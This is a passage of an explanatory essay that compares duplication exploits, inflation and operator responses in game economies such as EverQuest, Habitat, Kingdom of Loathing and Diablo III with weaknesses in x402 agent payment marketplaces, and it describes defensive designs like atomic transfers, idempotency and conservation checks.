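# Lessons from virtual world economies and governance for open marketplaces of AI agents

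## Virtual economies, agent marketplaces and how to compare them

A virtual world is a persistent online environment, usually a game, in which many users hold and trade items or currency recorded by an operator, the company or group that runs the world and can change its rules or records. An agent marketplace is a market in which AI agents choose, buy or sell services with little or no human approval of each trade. In both, most participants are strangers to each other, a new identity costs almost nothing, and software trades alongside people or in their place. Virtual worlds have operated under these conditions for decades and have a long record of counterfeiting, inflation, fraud and disputes over the rules. Agent marketplaces have very little record so far, since the most widely used way for agents to pay each other dates from May 2025.

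### The economy of a virtual world

A virtual world's economy is stored in a database. When one player sells a sword to another, the operator's server changes the sword's recorded owner and moves the payment from the buyer's account to the seller's. New currency enters through faucets, which are rules that create money, such as a reward for killing a monster. It leaves through sinks, which are rules that destroy money, such as repair fees or purchases from a shopkeeper run by the game's software. Trade between players only transfers existing currency. The daily change in the money supply is therefore the amount faucets created minus the amount sinks destroyed, unless a bug also created money.

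In *Virtual Worlds*, the economist Castronova (2001) treated one of these databases, the world of Norrath, as if it were a foreign country. Norrath is the setting of EverQuest, a fantasy game that a Sony company launched in 1999. Castronova, then at California State University, Fullerton, searched eight research databases and found no academic work on such economies, so he collected his own data. He played for about four months, recorded prices from auction sites and fan pages, and posted a survey that drew 3,619 answers in 48 hours.

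Norrath's shopkeepers bought unlimited quantities of any item at low prices and sold at high ones. Their purchases of loot added money to the economy (a faucet), and their sales of spells, ore and gems removed it (a sink). Players traded with one another at prices in between, and on each server they had settled on one marketplace. On 27 of the 40 servers, it was a tunnel near the city of Freeport, where 50 to 100 people at a time stood shouting offers.

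Players also sold Norrath's currency, the platinum piece, for dollars. Across 616 auctions the average price was a little over one cent, more than a Japanese yen was worth at the time. At that rate a typical character earned $3.42 an hour. Castronova estimated total output from sales of whole accounts, which mostly went for $500 to $1,000. He calculated from these sales that one level of a character's experience was worth about $13. Multiplied by the levels that players gained, this came to roughly $135 million a year, or $2,266 per head, about the same as in Russia.

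The comparison with Russia is generous. The per-head figure is based on the roughly 60,000 people online at any moment, and dividing by the roughly 400,000 subscribers instead would give about $340. The method also values every level that anyone gained at the price a few hundred buyers had paid. The survey respondents were readers of fan sites, and Castronova knew this and tried to correct for it by reweighting their answers.

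The dollar trade itself is harder to dismiss, because people were paying for database entries that Sony regarded as its own property. Sony pressed eBay and Yahoo to shut the auctions down in January 2001, but on a single Thursday that September, one website still showed 112 completed sales of goods for about $9,200 and 32 sales of currency for $3,700. Norrath also had deflation. Items never wore out, so the stock of them grew with every hunt, and the price of a basket of 29 goods fell 29 percent between the end of 2000 and the third quarter of 2001. Slate reported that nearly 16,000 people had downloaded the paper in a year, which made it the most popular article in the history of the Economics Research Network, an online library of economics papers.

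The follow-up, *On Virtual Economies* (Castronova, 2002), is more useful for comparing markets because it deals with how virtual economies differ from ordinary ones. One example is price controls. Economists usually oppose them because a price floor leaves a surplus that someone must buy up, and a price ceiling leaves a shortage that someone must ration. The operator of a virtual world can delete the surplus or create the missing goods at almost no cost, so the usual objection doesn't apply and the operator can peg many prices wherever it likes.

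That power had no political check. Castronova wrote that under EverQuest's licence agreement, a player could build up assets worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, lose them to a coding error and have no claim to damages. He called game owners dictators whose only reason to be benevolent was the need to stay profitable. Players could complain on message boards or leave.

### One purchase by an agent

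An AI agent is a program, now built on a large language model, that plans and carries out tasks for a person or organisation, called its principal. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, reserves the term "autonomous financial agent" for an agent that holds funds or payment credentials and plans and executes transactions itself, without needing a human to approve each one. This excludes tools that wait for a human to confirm and older trading bots that follow fixed rules.

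Suppose such an agent is preparing a report and needs a table of freight prices from a service its principal has never used. It starts by searching the Bazaar, a catalogue run by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. A service is listed there once it completes a single paid call through Coinbase's payment system. Coinbase advises buyers to treat the Bazaar as "a catalog, not an endorsement" and does not claim that a listed service works or that its answers are correct. This advice is sound, because when Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent one request to each of 910 web hosts advertised there for *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, only 474 replied with a live demand for payment.

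The agent picks a seller and requests the table from its server. The server responds with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", along with a price, the token it accepts, the network to pay on and an address to pay to. The code was almost unused for decades until the x402 protocol revived it. x402 lets software pay for a web request inside the request itself, usually in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold the value of a dollar. Coinbase developed the protocol, which launched in May 2025 according to the x402 project, and a foundation under the Linux Foundation has hosted it since April 2026.

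To pay, the agent signs an authorisation that fixes the amount, the recipient, the network and an expiry time, then resends its request with the signature attached. According to Cloudflare's *x402* page, the seller's server then either checks the payment itself or has a facilitator check it. A facilitator is an intermediary that submits the payment to a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly, and normally pays the network's fee. Coinbase's facilitator also screens both parties against sanctions lists, and charges a tenth of a cent per payment after the first thousand each month. The whole process takes about a second, and no human reviews the payment. The principal can set limits beforehand on the size of any one payment, on total spending over a period and on who may be paid.

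The server now returns the freight prices and a reference to the transaction. No step in the exchange checks whether the prices are right. If they are wrong, the agent cannot dispute the charge with a card company, because ordinary x402 payments are irreversible once settled. The agent gets a refund only if the seller chooses to make a second payment.

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for Ethereum-type blockchains with three public registries. One gives each agent an identity, one points to feedback from its customers, and one records independent checks of its work. The standard does not cover payments, although a proof of payment can accompany a rating. In the later wording on the Ethereum standards site, an agent's identity is a token that its holder can transfer to someone else, much as EverQuest players did with their accounts. Leaving a rating is optional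 and few agents do it, and the existing ratings are easy to fake.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers a different part of the purchase, which is proving afterwards what the principal had allowed. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies a "Checkout Mandate", which secures what the agent is buying, and a linked "Payment Mandate" for the payment. Both can serve as evidence in a dispute. Google announced the protocol in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, according to AP2's documentation. Mao and colleagues found no widely adopted implementation of AP2 in early 2026.

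### How large the market is

x402 leaves its payments on public ledgers, so outsiders can count them. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, did so for the 157 days from March 23 to August 26, 2026. They found 66 million payments worth $6.1 million in all, from 162,882 buyers to 50,390 providers. The median payment was one cent. The team worked at Circle, which issues the stablecoin that most x402 payments use, and so had no obvious reason to make the market look small.

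It is small, though, at about $39,000 a day in total, roughly three times what that one EverQuest trading site turned over on a Thursday in 2001. Ramji and colleagues put the next largest system for machine payments at about $270,000. Buyers also don't seem to stay. Of the 136,646 who paid someone in the 90 days before June 21, only 3,656 paid anyone in the 30 days after.

Even these figures need care, because a payment does not prove that anybody wanted anything. A person with two wallets can pay one from the other all day, and since facilitators usually cover the network fee, it costs that person almost nothing. Ling and colleagues tried to measure how much of this goes on. They took 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, on Base, the blockchain where they could identify payments most precisely, between September 2025 and June 2026. They then traced where the money in each wallet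 had come from and where it went next, and sorted the payments by what the trail could prove:

| What the trail shows | Share of payments |
| --- | --- |
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money circled inside a closed group of wallets | 21.20% |
| Internal: buyer and seller belong to one linked group that is not fully closed | 63.78% |
| Unattributed: the money reached a party outside any group they could identify | 15.02% |

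The middle row is the hardest to interpret because a linked group might be one operator faking demand or a legitimate company funding its customers' agents from a single treasury, and the ledger does not show which. Ling and colleagues therefore give a range for genuinely independent trade on Base. The lower bound is $187,861, the amount that reached services they could name in the catalogue. The upper bound is $20.3 million, the amount that was not provably manufactured, so the true figure could be a hundred times the lower bound. They also calculated that the network fees for the entire count came to about $355,583, all paid by facilitators, which suggests how cheaply anyone could produce a count like 136 million.

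These shares don't apply directly to the 66 million payments in the Circle dataset, which covers different dates and more blockchains and uses different counting rules. Ramji and colleagues removed self-payments, but two wallets with one owner would still look like a buyer and a provider. It seems safest to treat the 66 million as a count of transfers from an unknown number of customers.

### The sandbox economy

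*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, provides terms for comparing games and agent markets. It defines a "sandbox economy" as a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact with one another, and classifies such economies by their origin and their boundary. The origin is intentional if someone builds the economy for a purpose, or emergent if the economy arises as a by-product of people adopting the technology. The boundary can be permeable or impermeable, depending on how much events inside affect the ordinary economy and vice versa.

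They expect the default outcome to be emergent and highly permeable, which worries them. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs helped trigger a sudden collapse in share prices. A similar crash among agents, in a market with an open boundary, could affect people who had never used an agent. Complete separation would not work either, because a market that exchanged nothing with the outside would be useless. They suggest partial insulation, such as a special currency for agents with controls on how it converts into ordinary money.

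The framework does not place named markets on its grid, but three examples show how it works. Norrath was intentional, and Sony meant it to be impermeable to money. Project Entropia, a Swedish virtual world still in development when Castronova described it in 2001, was intentional and permeable by design: users would buy things with credit cards and take cash out by selling what they found. The x402 market is at the permeable end because every payment in it is already a claim on dollars. Its origin is mixed, but "emergent" is the better label. Coinbase designed the protocol, but anyone may open a shop or run a facilitator, and nobody planned the resulting collection of buyers and sellers.

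Norrath's position on the grid also bears on the proposal for a special agent currency. Platinum pieces were such a currency. The company that issued them controlled all the code and had banned conversion, but they still had a floating exchange rate against the dollar. Castronova's impression was that the ban had made little difference. Tomašev and colleagues argue that permeability is a collective property which no single actor controls, and the EverQuest case suggests they are right even where one actor controls nearly everything else. Two players could always settle in dollars outside the game and meet inside it to hand over the goods, and the principals of two agents could do the same.

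### When a lesson carries over

Whether people who run agent marketplaces can learn from a failure in a virtual world depends on whether its cause exists in those marketplaces and whether anyone there still has the power to use the game operator's remedy.

Prices in Norrath fell because durable goods piled up. A similar glut is unlikely to form when agents buy freight quotations or minutes of computing time, because they use what they buy and soon need more. Coding errors that wipe out someone's assets, however, can occur in agent marketplaces too. Coinbase withdrew its server support for one x402 payment scheme because the software could accept a buyer's payment without paying the seller. Sony could have patched every copy of Norrath at once, but Coinbase could remove the feature only from its own toolkit, not from other companies' x402 software.

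Most of the answers depend on four differences between the two kinds of market, and the biggest is probably control of the ledger. A game operator can edit any balance, delete any item and reverse any trade, because the ledger is its own database. In an x402 marketplace, the catalogue, the facilitator, the stablecoin and the blockchain may all belong to different parties, each with some power. For example, Coinbase can refuse to relay a payment that fails its screening, but the buyer can look for another facilitator. None of these parties can rewrite the whole record as a game operator can.

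A closely related question is whether payments can be reversed. In a game they can, if the operator is willing. An x402 payment cannot be reversed, even if it was made by mistake. For example, an agent that signs a second payment because the first is slow may pay twice. AP2's designers assume that disputes will happen and try to supply evidence for them, so the answer for agent commerce depends on which payment system the agent used.

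Whether losses are real money is a matter of degree. Players who had bought platinum pieces with dollars lost real money when a rule change made the pieces worthless. But the operator owed them nothing, and if it chose to compensate players, it could create replacement items for free. An agent marketplace that wants to compensate a cheated buyer has to find real dollars, and with a median sale of one cent, its fees will not cover much.

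Finally, game operators commonly forbid players to let software play for them, so evidence of automation is evidence of an offence. That inference fails in an agent marketplace, where every honest customer is automated. Ling and colleagues had this problem when they looked for fake trade with the methods that investigators use on other markets. Round-the-clock activity, high frequency and thousands of identical tiny amounts would ordinarily look suspicious, but an agent that pays a fixed tenth of a cent each time it calls a service produces the same pattern.

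## Preventing duplicated money and goods

A duplication bug creates a second copy of money or of an item that should exist only once. The copy is as good as the original because both are entries in the same database, so whoever finds the bug can spend or trade the copies until the operator notices. Most of these bugs are ordinary programming mistakes that software for agent marketplaces can also contain.

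### How a second copy comes about

Suppose Ana gives Ben a sword in a game that keeps their characters on different servers. Ben's server saves his inventory with the sword in it. Ana's server crashes before saving hers and restarts from an older copy, in which she still has the sword. Both players now have the sword. Players who discover this have a reason to cause crashes.

Two requests that arrive together can have the same effect without a crash, a problem programmers call a race condition. For example, the owner of an account holding 100 coins sends two orders at the same moment, each to withdraw 100. One copy of the program reads the balance and approves the first order. Before it writes the new balance, a second copy reads the old one and approves the second order, so the owner receives 200 coins.

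A number can also outgrow the space that a program reserves for it. A very common 32-bit format holds whole numbers up to 2,147,483,647. This is probably why listed prices on the exchange in the online game RuneScape stop at about 2.1 billion gold, a limit mentioned in PC Gamer's *Party Hats are 'pivotal' to the RuneScape economy*. Suppose a program without such a limit multiplies 3 million units by a price of 1,500. The right answer is 4.5 billion, but 32-bit arithmetic drops 4,294,967,296 of it, so the buyer pays 205,032,704, less than a twentieth of the price. An overflow of this kind hit Diablo III's auction house in 2013.

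Players can create money even when every program works as written. Many games have machines or shopkeepers that trade at fixed prices. If one of them pays more for an item than another charges, anyone can buy from the second, sell to the first, and create money on every trip.

### From Habitat to Prosperous Universe

That is what happened in Habitat, a graphical world for home computers that Lucasfilm Games built in the 1980s. *The Lessons of Lucasfilm's Habitat* (Morningstar and Farmer, 1990) explains that each vending machine had its own prices to give players a reason to shop around. By mistake, two machines sold items for less than the pawn machines paid for them. Players could buy dolls for 75 tokens and pawn them for 100, or buy crystal balls for 18,000 and pawn them for 30,000.

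A new character had 2,000 tokens. Trading dolls alone would have increased that by a third on each trip, enough to pay for a crystal ball after about eight trips, but an avatar could not carry enough dolls. The players bought boxes to carry them in and walked back and forth for hours. By morning the money supply had quintupled, and at least three people had between 100,000 and 500,000 tokens each, according to the 1988 account that Farmer (2026) republished in *Recovering a Lost Document*.

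The operators found out from their daily database report. They assumed the software had a bug and were puzzled that nobody had reported one. When they wrote to the two richest players, the players replied that they had got the money "fair and square" and refused to say how. The players had a point, since every machine had charged and paid exactly its listed prices.

RuneScape's case in 2003 seems to have had a different cause. Party hats were a holiday item from 2001 that the operator, Jagex, never reissued, and players treated them as investments. According to the RuneScape Classic Wiki, Jagex learned on 7 November 2003 that somebody was creating new ones. The next day, Jagex posted a notice, *Item bug fix (updated)* (2003), announcing that it had closed the loophole. It thanked players for more than 600 messages received within a couple of hours and advised them not to trade the hats for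 a few days.

The explanation of the bug comes from fan sites and may be unreliable. According to Know Your Meme, a player experimenting with an unofficial version of the game's client, the program on the player's own computer, found that it could create any item that doesn't stack. The RuneScape Wiki also blames a third-party program. If they are right, Jagex's server was accepting instructions that it should have refused. Habitat's designers had a rule that the central system "shall not assume the validity of anything a player computer tells it". They broke the rule in a few places where cheating seemed harmless, and players cheated in those places.

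Online claims that there were more than two million extra hats usually lack a source, so the price is a better guide to the damage. PCGamesN reports that the price peaked at around 15 million gold in 2003, fell sharply, and recovered about a year later. New players and general inflation were pushing prices up at the time, which may have hidden some of the loss.

In August 2005, the operator of EverQuest II, the sequel to the game Castronova studied, got a faster warning of counterfeiting. Slashdot's *Crackers Slam EQ2 Economy* (2005), quoting the news site GameSpot, reports that the money in the game grew by a fifth in about 24 hours. Alarms went off on a Saturday, and staff had removed most of the counterfeit money by Sunday. Meanwhile, the counterfeiters had begun offering the fake money for dollars on the operator's own auction site.

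The original EverQuest later had a slower and apparently worse case of duplication. A bug in the tradeskill depot, which stores crafting materials, let players copy items. MeinMMO's *The economy of a large, old MMORPG is currently being destroyed* relays a YouTuber's account that players had known about the bug for more than a week. Presumably they sold the copies to shopkeepers, who bought unlimited quantities when Castronova studied the game. The YouTuber also reported that the price of a Krono, a tradable item that grants playing time, rose from 65,000 platinum pieces to 2 million. That is one player's figure, but ordinary demand can't easily explain a thirtyfold rise. An emergency patch didn't satisfy players, and some were giving away platinum and Krono to make the exploit harder to reverse.

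The 2026 attacks on Prosperous Universe, an online game about running companies in space, combined duplicated goods with an automated buyer. *Under Attack*, by Michi, one of the game's developers, describes investigating a player with more than ten accounts and noticing that one account's ship held far more fuel than it could have obtained. A bug in the feature for transferring several materials at once could create almost unlimited fuel. Michi deleted the accounts and fixed the bug, then heard on Discord, a chat service, that a company only a few minutes old was again trading enormous amounts of fuel.

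Michi found a second bug, involving ship flights, only by going through the database's record of events after another attack. In the meantime, the attackers had been selling fuel to the market maker, an automated trader that creates the currency it pays with. It created roughly 10 billion units during the attacks. Some of that money disappeared when Michi deleted the accounts, and the lasting rise in the money supply was visible but smaller than the developers had feared.

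### Writing transfers that cannot half-happen

To prevent Ana and Ben from both owning the sword, the transfer must either complete fully or have no effect. The database writes Ana's loss and Ben's gain to a log as one unit. After a crash, it applies the complete units and discards the incomplete ones. If the transfer involves two servers, each first records that it is ready, and then a coordinator records the decision to go ahead. A server that restarts must look up that decision before doing anything else. A simpler design gives each item a single record with a field for its owner. Transferring the sword then changes only that field, so there are no separate inventories to keep consistent.

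Similarly, to prevent the double withdrawal, the program must check the balance and deduct the money in one step that no other request can interrupt. Limits on quantities and totals stop overflows. For machines that trade at fixed prices, the operator can check that no machine pays more for an item than any machine charges for it. With that check, Habitat's operators would have found the mispriced dolls before the players did.

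Unique serial numbers let an operator detect copies afterwards, because if two swords have the same number, at least one is counterfeit. Identical appearance doesn't prove counterfeiting, since some duplicates are legitimate. In the action game Last Epoch, one feature can produce up to 12 exact duplicates, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Last Epoch developers would appreciate it if you’d stop committing forgery, please*, and the developer planned a special graphic to mark the legitimate ones. Serial numbers don't help when a bug triggers the game's own routine for making items, since each false item then gets a new number. To detect those items, the operator needs a record of which event created each item, such as a particular monster's death or a particular purchase.

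Requests should also be safe to repeat, a property programmers call idempotency. Networks lose messages, so a program that gets no answer will usually send the request again. To prevent a duplicate sale, the buyer's program attaches an order number, which the server stores with the result. If the same number arrives again, the server returns the stored result instead of making a second sale. This works only if the server records the number before it delivers anything.

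### The conservation check

None of these measures protects against a mistake that nobody has thought of. For that, operators can check the whole ledger. Opening balances plus faucets minus sinks should equal closing balances. Suppose a game has two servers, East and West, and keeps a separate log of transfers between them:

| Coins | East | West | Whole game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening balances | 600,000 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |
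| Plus faucets | 40,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Minus sinks | 30,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Plus transfers in | 10,000 | 25,000 | 35,000 |
| Minus transfers out | 25,000 | 10,000 | 35,000 |
| Expected closing balances | 595,000 | 415,000 | 1,010,000 |
| Actual closing balances | 598,500 | 415,000 | 1,013,500 |
| Gap | 3,500 | 0 | 3,500 |

The last column shows that 3,500 coins have no recorded origin, and the other two columns show that they are on East. The operator repeats the sum hour by hour and finds that the gap appeared between 2 and 3 p.m., when East crashed. The transfer log shows three payments from East to West just before the crash, of 1,200, 800 and 1,500 coins, totaling 3,500. West saved the incoming payments, but East restarted from a copy made before they were sent, so the senders still have the money. A gap of exactly 4,294,967,296 coins would instead almost certainly mean an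 overflow.

The best real example is Star Wars Galaxies, another Sony game. In *Astromech Stats*, Koster (2004) recounts that staff compared the credits entering and leaving the game and found that more were steadily leaving than entering. Players should have been going bankrupt, but they weren't. The staff concluded that much of the money must be counterfeit, looked for a duplication bug, found one and removed trillions of credits. They were alerted only by the lack of bankruptcies, which suggests that nobody had been routinely adding up the balances.

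A conservation check would not have caught the Habitat players. The pawn machines' payments were an ordinary faucet, so the books would have balanced while the money supply quintupled. An alarm on money supply growth catches that case, but it can't identify the cause. *Unconventional Exchange* (2019), a paper on statistical methods for virtual goods, lists several causes of hyperinflation, including duplication bugs, badly set faucets and sinks, and gold farmers, who collect game currency to sell for real money. All of these can increase the money supply, but only duplication should leave the books unbalanced, so it makes sense to run both tests.

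These checks are also worth running on goods. In Prosperous Universe, the currency books could have balanced if the logs counted the market maker's payments as a faucet, but the fuel books could not, because no one had produced the fuel. Michi did this check informally by noticing that a tank was too full.

### Copies that break no ledger

All this assumes that the operator can tell a copy from a legitimate new item, which can be hard. In Second Life, a virtual world run by Linden Lab, residents design clothes, furniture and buildings and sell them to one another for a currency they can exchange for dollars. In November 2006, a program called CopyBot let users copy the look of other people's objects and avatars without paying.

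CopyBot duplicated goods without exploiting a bug in the ledger. To show a dress on a customer's screen, Linden Lab's servers have to send its shape and surface pattern to the customer's computer, and CopyBot used that information to build a new object. The new dress had its own identifier and a proper record of its creation, nobody's balance changed, and the original stayed where it was, so a conservation check would have found nothing. The designer lost only the ability to charge for something scarce. Merchants closed their shops in protest, and Linden Lab declared unauthorised copying with such tools a breach of its terms of service. That rule governed conduct, and it had no effect until somebody noticed the copying and complained.

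Copying is a serious problem for agent marketplaces because agents mostly sell information. An agent that buys a table of freight prices can resell it a thousand times, and every payment will be valid. Registering the table as a unique blockchain token would not help, because the table itself could still be copied. Farmer, writing in 2022 about such tokens in games, called them an unreliable pointer to a resource and noted that people freely copied the images they pointed to.

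Paid content can also leak without a dishonest buyer. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, put nginx, a common web server program, between buyers and a paid service and turned on its cache, which stores recent answers for reuse. After one paid request, the cache gave the content to all 1,000 unpaid requests that followed. When the service marked its answers as not to be stored, no unpaid request received the content. One public test service they examined was leaking this way.

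That mistake is easy to fix, but resale by buyers is harder to prevent. CopyBot suggests a partial defence, because it could not copy scripts, the programs that made objects move or respond. Scripts ran on Linden Lab's servers and were never sent to customers. A seller of freight prices could likewise keep the full table and answer one question at a time, or sell prices that go out of date by the next day, but neither method would protect a finished report.

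### What a blockchain guards

A public blockchain is very good at preventing one kind of duplication, in which an agent pays two sellers with the same dollar. In the most common x402 scheme, each payment contains a one-time number, and the stablecoin's contract rejects any number it has already processed. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found no repeated numbers in live settlement records.

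Sellers have no such guard. Li and colleagues sent 1,000 simultaneous copies of a single payment, worth a tenth of a cent, to a service on a test network. In the worst round, the service delivered 248 times, but the blockchain settled the payment only once. As in the double withdrawal, each copy passed the check because the payment had not yet settled. By the time the blockchain rejected the repeats, the service had already sent its answers.

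Ling and colleagues ran a similar test on a live network, using Coinbase's own facilitator and a shop they had set up. In 3 of 50 rounds of 20 simultaneous requests, the shop delivered twice for one payment. They also cite a user's report that four out of five simultaneous requests had received the same proof of payment. The fault is not confined to badly written amateur software, but these results don't establish how often sellers lose money, because three rounds are too few for a reliable rate and 248 is the worst result from one server.

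Recording the payment's number before delivering prevents duplicates. When Li and colleagues added this step to their test server, the duplicates stopped. But only one of the three x402 software kits they audited prevented duplicates, and only in a stricter mode that settles each payment before replying. Ling and colleagues propose that the facilitator mark a number as pending when it first appears and reject any other request that uses it. Part of the x402 software for Solana, another blockchain, already keeps a record of each payment for 120 seconds.

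The same race loses sellers more money when the price isn't known in advance, as with AI-generated text. One x402 scheme lets the buyer authorise a maximum and the seller collect the actual cost afterwards. Ling and colleagues authorised one cent and sent 50 requests at once. The seller's system checked each request against the same unspent allowance and served them all, delivering about 4.7 cents' worth of text. It collected on only four requests, for a tenth of a cent. Moving the maximum into escrow before the work starts and returning the remainder afterwards would prevent this, but would require extra transactions. Only 39 listed services used the scheme, so few sellers are exposed so far.

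A problem like the one with Ana's and Ben's sword can also arise in agent marketplaces. A seller may deliver as soon as a payment appears on the blockchain, which may then drop the payment while reorganising its latest records. Li and colleagues simulated this and found that up to 5.18 percent of deliveries went unpaid, but they had set the chance of a reorganisation at 5 percent, so the result mostly reflects that assumption. The increase in waiting time is more informative. Requiring more confirmations raised the time to a final payment from 1.6 seconds to 25.1, which is a long wait for a one-cent lookup.

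Buyers can also lose money, because a facilitator may stop waiting and report that a payment failed even though the blockchain later confirms it. If the agent pays again, it uses a new one-time number, so the blockchain correctly accepts both payments. That number identifies a signature, but the agent needs one that identifies the purchase and stays the same across attempts to pay. Refunds have the same weakness, since a program that retries a slow refund may send the money twice.

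If a marketplace lets agents deposit stablecoins and spend credits inside the site, the blockchain does not protect those credits. They are rows in a database, as platinum pieces were, and every bug described above can duplicate them. A game operator can delete counterfeit platinum, but an agent that withdraws duplicated credits takes real stablecoins with it. Such a marketplace should run the conservation check before it allows large withdrawals.

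Paying twice for the same work is harder to prevent. Mao and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a proposed Ethereum standard that treats each task as a job that moves from open to funded to submitted to a final state. A contract that follows this standard can ensure that it pays for each job only once. But an agent can submit the same report for two separately numbered jobs, and both payments will follow the contract's rules. Comparing the files will detect an exact copy but not a paraphrase.

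Mao and colleagues argue that a final blockchain record does not imply a correct transaction, and the experiments support them. However, they give x402 too much credit by listing it among the mechanisms that can tie a payment to a particular request. In practice, the signature in the common scheme does not cover the item being bought. Ling and colleagues used a payment signed for one item to obtain another at the same price in 100 out of 100 attempts, and none of Coinbase's four official kits had a sound check against this.

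The coding defences carry over almost unchanged, and any seller can adopt them. The conservation check is harder to transfer because no one has all the records. For an x402 service, it would compare deliveries with settled payments. The payments are public, but the deliveries are recorded in each seller's private logs. A facilitator is best placed to spot repeated use of a payment, if sellers send it every request to verify. On Base, one facilitator operator handled settlement for 195 of the 263 active sellers that Ling and colleagues counted. A lock in that operator's system would protect most of that market at once, but the same sellers would be exposed if the system had a fault.

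## Responding once an exploit is under way

Fixing a bug stops new copies but leaves the existing ones in circulation. An operator has five ways of dealing with those, and it usually has to start before it knows how much false money there is. They make sense in roughly this order:

1. Freeze trade. This keeps the copies where they are while staff look for the bug. Honest users lose their income from trade until it resumes, so the freeze should cover only the channels that the copies can move through. It has to come within minutes. It needs no records, only a switch that the operator has already built and tested.
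2. Roll everything back, if the copies have reached many honest people and the bug is recent. A rollback restores all records to an earlier state, which erases every later transaction. Honest users lose whatever they have earned since then, so the operator has a few hours to decide. It needs a complete backup and has to know when the first copy appeared.
3. Trace the copies and confiscate them, if a rollback would erase too much. Honest users lose little if the operator takes only from people who used the bug, and a lot if it also takes from everyone those people paid. This can take days if trade is frozen. It needs a log of every transfer, with the amount, the time and both parties.
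4. Drain a large remainder slowly by adding sinks. Honest users face high prices in the meantime, and their savings buy less. Draining takes weeks or months, and a rough estimate of the surplus is enough to start.
5. Accept the loss, if the remainder is too small to move prices. Honest users bear a little inflation. There is no deadline, but without reliable totals the operator is only guessing that the remainder is small.

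### When a rollback does less harm

Suppose a player creates 1,000,000 false coins at noon and immediately spends them all with ten honest sellers. Every four hours, each person who has false coins pays half of them to someone new. Honest players across the whole game together earn the equivalent of 50,000 coins an hour.

| Hours after noon | Honest holders | False coins each | Honest earnings a rollback would erase |
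| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 4 | 20 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| 12 | 80 | 12,500 | 600,000 |
| 20 | 320 | 3,125 | 1,000,000 |
| 24 | 640 | 1,563 | 1,200,000 |

Confiscating all the false coins takes 1,000,000 coins from honest people at every hour in the table. A rollback takes less from them until 8 a.m. the next day, and more after that. In general, a rollback does less harm than confiscation as long as the false money in honest hands is worth more than everything honest people have earned since the bug appeared.

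The result depends heavily on how much the exploiter has spent. If he still had 900,000 of the coins, confiscation would take only 100,000 from honest people, and a rollback would be cheaper for just two hours. The operator could also seize only his 900,000 and take nothing from honest people.

Delay also makes confiscation harder. If checking an account takes 15 minutes, 20 accounts take five hours and 640 take 160 hours. A freeze at 4 p.m. keeps the number at 20, but if people can still play and earn, a rollback erases more of their earnings with every hour that passes. Closing the whole game keeps the number of accounts from growing and also prevents this further loss.

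The comparison leaves out some effects of both remedies. A rollback gives the ten sellers their goods back, whereas confiscation alone leaves them with neither goods nor money. But a rollback also erases achievements that have no price and affects people who never handled the false coins. An operator could reasonably want the comparison to favor a rollback by a wide margin before choosing it.

Tracing is also less exact than the table suggests, because real balances mix false coins with genuine ones. The game designer Koster (2007), in *VGSummit2007*, wrote that an operator has to link each transfer to the next and treat whole accounts as "tainted". Suppose an honest player has 300 coins, sells a shield for 100 false ones and then pays a friend 100. The friend receives no false coins if the oldest coins leave first, 100 if the newest do, and 25 if every payment is a proportional mix. The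 operator can't tell from the log which rule is right. Numbering each coin would show which ones the friend received, but Koster said that a busy game has trillions of units of currency, too many for any database a game could reasonably afford.

### Kingdom of Loathing, August 2004

Kingdom of Loathing is a comic browser game whose currency is called meat. Using an item called the meat vortex could cost a player some meat, and a player who had none should have got an error. Instead, according to KoL Wiki's *Bugmeat*, the game tried to store a negative balance in a field that held only positive numbers, so a balance of minus one became 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 meat.

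Word of the exploit got out on August 8, 2004. KoL Wiki's *Black Sunday* recounts that players bought out the player-run shops in the Mall within hours, and were also copying items through a bug in clans' shared stores. The Escapist's *The Economics of Meat* adds that ordinary items such as bat haggis went from a few thousand meat to billions. Mall listings can't have gone that high, because the developer's announcements, collected in KoL Wiki's *History of Loathing (2004)*, show that prices were capped at 99,999 meat until August 11 and 999,999,999 afterwards. The low cap may help explain the empty shops, since sellers could not raise their prices enough to deter a buyer with quintillions of meat.

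Many players wanted a rollback. The developer, known as Jick, wrote that he was looking for the solution that would least harm "the innocent" and might need several days. He apparently left trade open but let shop owners limit how much each customer could buy in a day, so that resellers couldn't empty any shop that lowered its prices.

He then removed meat by force and by persuasion. A developer-run character called Don Pygoscelis automatically took large sums from exploiters. A new shop, Uncle P's Antiques, sold entry to a chat channel for 500 million meat and a useless accessory named Mr. Exploiter for a billion. Raffles removed more meat over the following weeks. The wiki records at least one very long ban but doesn't give the total number of bans.

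The shop can't have removed most of the meat. A player with the maximum balance could have bought 18 billion Mr. Exploiters, so the direct seizures must have removed the largest sums, while the shop and raffles removed meat that had already spread.

Confiscation caused a new problem in 2007, after players found another way to create meat. They spent roughly 20 to 30 billion of it in the Mall, much of it on very rare items. When they got around a first patch, the administrators disabled their accounts, which also took those items out of circulation. KoL Wiki reports an outcry from other players, and the operator responded by raffling off new copies of the items.

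### Diablo III, May 2013

Blizzard's action game Diablo III had an auction house where players could trade gold for real money. On May 7, 2013, a patch in the Americas raised the maximum stack of gold from 1 million to 10 million. According to a statement by production director John Hight, preserved in PureDiablo's *Blizzard's Official Statement on Diablo 3 Auction House Duping*, the larger numbers caused an overflow when a player cancelled an auction, so the player got back more gold than he had put up. The exploit required billions of gold to start with, and 415 players used it for gain.

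Blizzard halted all gold trades and had a patch in place within 30 minutes, according to *Diablo III gold dupe bug fixed with no rollback* (Schuster, 2013). The auction houses stayed closed longer, until staff had audited every transaction from the affected period.

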